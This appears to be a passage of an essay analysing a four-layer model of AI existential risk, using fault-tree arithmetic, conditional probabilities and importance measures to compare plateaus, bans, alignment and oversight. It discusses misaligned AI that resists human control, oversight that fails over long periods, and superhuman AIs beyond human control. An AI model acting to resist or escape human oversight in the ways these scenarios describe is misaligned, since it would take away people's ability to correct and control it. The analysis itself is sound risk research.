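Every row requires four failures, yet the pessimist's result is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Their failure probabilities for each layer differ only by a factor of nine, but the model multiplies four of these together. In another example, each layer has a 5% to 25% chance of success. The paper puts the resulting risk between 24% and 81%, although the lower figure should be about 32%.

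A single fatal event with a 1% probability would be far less likely than the pessimist's four failures. Four independent, equally likely failures would each need a probability of about 74% for the chance of all four happening to equal that of one event with a 30% probability.

Adding a requirement to a cut set never makes that set more probable, but it barely lowers the probability if the requirement is almost certain to be met, as with Carlsmith's sixth premise.

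Anyone sure that no technical plateau will occur can drop the first layer, which lowers the order to three. The risk then rises to 0.1% for the strong optimist and 72.9% for the pessimist.

Cappelen and colleagues think the challenges facing each layer rule out strong optimism, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. The conclusion depends on the 80% figure. Someone who gives the plateaus a 95% chance of saving humanity, and alignment or oversight a 50% chance of working, gets a risk of 2.5%.

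The estimate for alignment is also disputed. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they don't necessarily want enough power to wipe out their neighbours. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, which might not be true of humans and a superintelligence. If Svarc's objection persuaded the pessimist to raise the estimate for alignment from 10% to 50%, the risk would fall from 65.6% to 36.5%, but the order would not change.

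### Why the estimates are conditional

The probability of destruction in this model is:

P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given that neither plateau occurs) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

As with Carlsmith's premises, multiplying the probabilities is correct even if the layers affect one another, as long as each estimate is conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

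Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to four biased coins. Humanity tosses each coin after the first only if the previous one lands tails, and dies if all four do. For the fourth coin, all that matters is its chance of landing tails after the first three have.

Conditional estimates also avoid arguments about which layer deserves the credit. Suppose humanity bans a kind of AI that nobody could have built anyway. We could credit either plateau with saving humanity, but the calculation uses only the probability of a ban if such AI can be built. The paper compares this to a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. Once the calculation includes the first company's chance of rescuing the castaway, the remaining input is the chance that the second would send a boat if the first did not.

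People may still supply the wrong numbers. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if people can align it. Suppose someone knows nothing about the layers and gives each a 50% chance of working. If half of oversight's chance comes from methods that need aligned AI, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. The risk of catastrophe then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%, an increase of half, though Grossi says roughly a third. He then adds a third kind of oversight, banning the research, which is useless once a ban has failed. Dividing the original 50% equally among the three kinds leaves oversight a 16.7% chance and raises the risk to 10.4%.

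This does not show that the model's formula is wrong, because the moderate optimist's 50% for oversight is already meant to assume that alignment has failed. Dividing the chance equally between methods is also arbitrary. But Grossi shows how easy it is to estimate how well oversight would work in general and mistakenly use that figure instead of the conditional one.

### Separate challenges and shared causes

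Cappelen and colleagues claim that the challenges to each layer are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. A technical plateau is doubtful because AI has improved quickly and attracts a lot of money and talent. A ban would require worldwide agreement, but every developer gains by continuing. Alignment is difficult because AI may compete with people for scarce resources and resist human control.

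To prevent catastrophe, oversight would have to be almost perfect for thousands of years. Suppose it had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one fatal failure would be about 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and 95% over three thousand. So a barrier that is strong in any one year can be weak over a long period, even if the number of failures needed for catastrophe stays the same.

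However, layers that face different challenges do not necessarily fail independently. The paper concedes that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in strategic conflict with humanity is harder both to align and to control, and fallible human checks are a problem for both layers.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance of serious conflict between AI and humans. If it occurs, alignment and oversight each fail with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't, each fails with probability 0.2. Each layer still fails half the time overall, but both fail 34% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if their failures were independent. If each of the two plateaus also has a 50% chance of failing, the total risk rises from 6.25% to 8.5%. Soares's point about general human competence suggests another shared cause, since the same incompetence could undermine both a ban and alignment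 work.

The model may also have too few layers. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that it can leave out ways to survive and so overestimate the risk. His example is a balance of power among many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned and beyond human control. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth layer. They agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. Other reasons are possible but, in their view, unlikely.

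The comparison works only if humanity's ways of surviving AI are as familiar as people's reasons for missing parties. Grossi thinks nobody knows how many ways of surviving have been left out. Adding one layer with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of catastrophe, and adding four would reduce it to 0.39%.

Dung proposes combining this method with arguments such as Carlsmith's, which describe particular routes to disaster and so give a lower bound. If that lower bound exceeds this method's upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 conflicts in this way with the strong optimist's 0.01% over thousands of years. Their definitions of disaster differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a 500-fold gap.

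The model's upper bound also doesn't cover every risk to which AI contributes. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI race could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone builds extremely powerful AI. Such a disaster would bypass the four layers.

### When the order itself is uncertain

A person can also be unsure whether catastrophe needs one failure or four. Suppose you give 10% credence to the view that a single failure with a probability of 0.3 is enough. You give the other 90% to the view that catastrophe needs four independent failures, each also with a probability of 0.3. The total probability is:

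0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ = 0.03 + 0.0073 ≈ 3.7%

About four-fifths of that estimated risk comes from the possibility that a single failure is enough, even though you are 90% confident that none is.

The same kind of calculation applies to any reassuring argument that might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

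A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Audits of spreadsheets in real use have found errors in about 88% of them.

Doubt about the argument matters most when its estimate is very low. A 1% chance that the four-layer structure is wrong, with a 10% risk of destruction in that case, raises the strong optimist's estimate about elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%. It lowers the pessimist's estimate slightly, from 65.6% to 65.1%.

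The result for one failure versus four also depends on the inputs:

| Credence that one failure is enough | Probability of that failure | Probability of each of the four failures | Total probability of catastrophe | Share from the single-failure view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.4% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.2% | 41% |
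| 10% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.6% | 35% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 for the first, then 0.7 for each of the others | 12.3% | 24% |

Starting from the first row and changing one input at a time, the four-failure view contributes more than half of the risk in any of these cases:

- The credence that one failure is enough falls below about 2.6%.
- The probability of the single fatal failure falls below about 7%.
- The probability of each of the four failures rises above about 43%.
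- The first of the four failures raises the probability of each later one above about 48%.

If barriers are unreliable or tend to fail together, catastrophes that require several failures can therefore be the main danger, even for someone who is fairly open to the single-failure view. The risk of barriers failing together matters most for AI, because it is rarely safe to assume that they fail independently.

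The credences are the weakest part of the calculation, because they rest only on people's judgement of the arguments. Barrett and Baum's suggestion of assigning probabilities to their uncertain gates has the same weakness. The calculation still shows how confident someone would have to be to safely ignore the single-failure view.

### What each view recommends

If one failure would be fatal and no later barrier could work, the only remedy is to prevent that failure, for example by not building the system. In the four-layer model, a person who expects alignment and oversight to fail, and who sees no technical plateau coming, has only a ban on extremely powerful AI left as a barrier. The probability of destruction is then the probability that humanity does not impose the ban or that the ban eventually fails.

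Cappelen and colleagues consider banning only systems more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or even programming languages. They also mention controls on the specialised chips that large models need. The mildest ban would be the easiest to accept, but the boundary between allowed and forbidden systems would be unclear. They also note that accidents have set back technologies such as airships, but none of these cases shows that a ban could last a thousand years.

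They think an accident may be the most plausible trigger for a ban, so preventing one can have a hidden downside. Imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nobody is hurt, nobody bans further development. In 2040, a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban. In their reply to critics, they stress that this does not mean causing accidents.

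They add that people who take this seriously may prefer to hold developers liable after an accident, rather than require a licence before release. That advice fits poorly with the single-failure view. Liability is useless if the accident leaves nobody to make a claim, and a system that could cause such an accident may not cause a smaller one first as a warning. Licensing at least lets a regulator refuse release before the accident happens.

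The priorities differ for the other layers. Someone confident of a technical plateau can focus on lesser harms such as misinformation. For alignment, Cappelen and colleagues recommend technical research, and also treating AI systems well and perhaps giving them rights, so that they have less reason for conflict. For oversight, they recommend investing in tools that detect and disable misaligned systems.

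If the main problem is a missing barrier, adding it could lower the risk. A missing barrier counts as one that always fails, as real-time monitoring did in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. The moderate optimist would put the risk of destruction at 12.5% in a world without any oversight, and at 6.25% with oversight that works half the time. One candidate is scalable oversight, in which people use AI they already trust to check more capable AI. But the new barrier has to work in the cases where the others have failed, and it may not if the trusted AI shares the flaws of the AI it checks.

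If several barriers already exist, keeping them independent can matter more than strengthening any one of them. Suppose four barriers each fail independently 30% of the time, and there is also a 5% chance that a shared cause defeats them all. The total risk is 5.8%. Halving the failure rate of one barrier reduces it only to 5.4%, while halving the chance of the shared cause reduces it to 3.3%.

### Which barrier to improve

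Engineers use importance measures to decide which part of a system to work on. The best known, Birnbaum's measure, is how much the probability of the top event changes per unit change in one component's failure probability, with everything else fixed. When the top event requires every component to fail, the measure for one component is the product of the other components' failure probabilities. For oversight in the alignment fan's example, it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

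| Layer | Probability that it fails | Birnbaum's measure | Risk of destruction if that probability falls by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 0.24 | 19.2% |
| Cultural plateau | 80% | 0.27 | 18.9% |
| Alignment | 50% | 0.43 | 17.3% |
| Oversight | 60% | 0.36 | 18.0% |

The original risk was 21.6%, so improving alignment reduces it most, even though alignment was already the most reliable layer. Whether the usual advice to repair the weakest part applies depends on the system's structure, according to lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Birnbaum's measure is highest for the most reliable component when any one working component is enough to keep the system working, and for the least reliable when the system needs all of them, as a chain needs every link.

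So people who disagree about the fault tree can disagree about where to spend money, even if they agree about every probability. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of working and oversight has an independent 20% chance.

| What survival requires | Risk now | Risk if alignment improves by 10 points | Risk if oversight improves by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either alignment or oversight | 16% | 8% | 14% |
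| Both alignment and oversight | 84% | 82% | 76% |

Someone who thinks either is enough should improve alignment, while someone who thinks both are necessary, as in Soares's simple model of survival, should improve oversight.

Repairing the weakest barrier can still make sense when any one barrier is enough to prevent catastrophe, because a ten-percentage-point improvement is easier for some barriers than for others. According to a manual from the software company PTC, improvements are usually much cheaper early in a component's development, when its reliability is low, and importance measures should be used as guides rather than fixed rules. Halving any barrier's failure probability halves the total risk, so the best barrier to improve is the one whose failure probability is easiest to halve. That may take only a few basic checks for a neglected barrier but years of research for a mature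 one. Some barriers may be impossible to improve. For example, people can do little to make a technical plateau more likely, since it depends mainly on how hard the science is.

Dependence between components makes the ranking less reliable. Miziuła and Navarro show in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that definitions of the measure that agree for independent components differ when the components are dependent. Changing one component may then change the others as well, and Grossi fears that a failed ban would have this effect. In his scenario, a warning leads to a ban and funding for AI research dries up. A powerful AI still arrives, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date.

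In the alignment fan's example, work that raised the chance of a successful ban from 20% to 30% would reduce the risk from 21.6% to 18.9%. But if the same work also raised the probability that oversight fails from 60% to 70%, the risk would be 22.1%, slightly higher than the original 21.6%. A country that pursues a ban therefore has reason to keep funding research on oversight.

Uncertainty about the order complicates the choice further. In the calculation that gave 3.7%, halving the probability of the single fatal failure removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, while halving the probability of one of the four separate failures removes less than 0.4. The first change reduces risk about four times as much, even though the single-failure view has only 10% credence. But the same event may appear in both views. Running a misaligned system, for instance, could be fatal by itself on one view and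 the first of four failures on the other. Halving the probability of that event would halve the total risk, so people would not need to settle the order before working on it.
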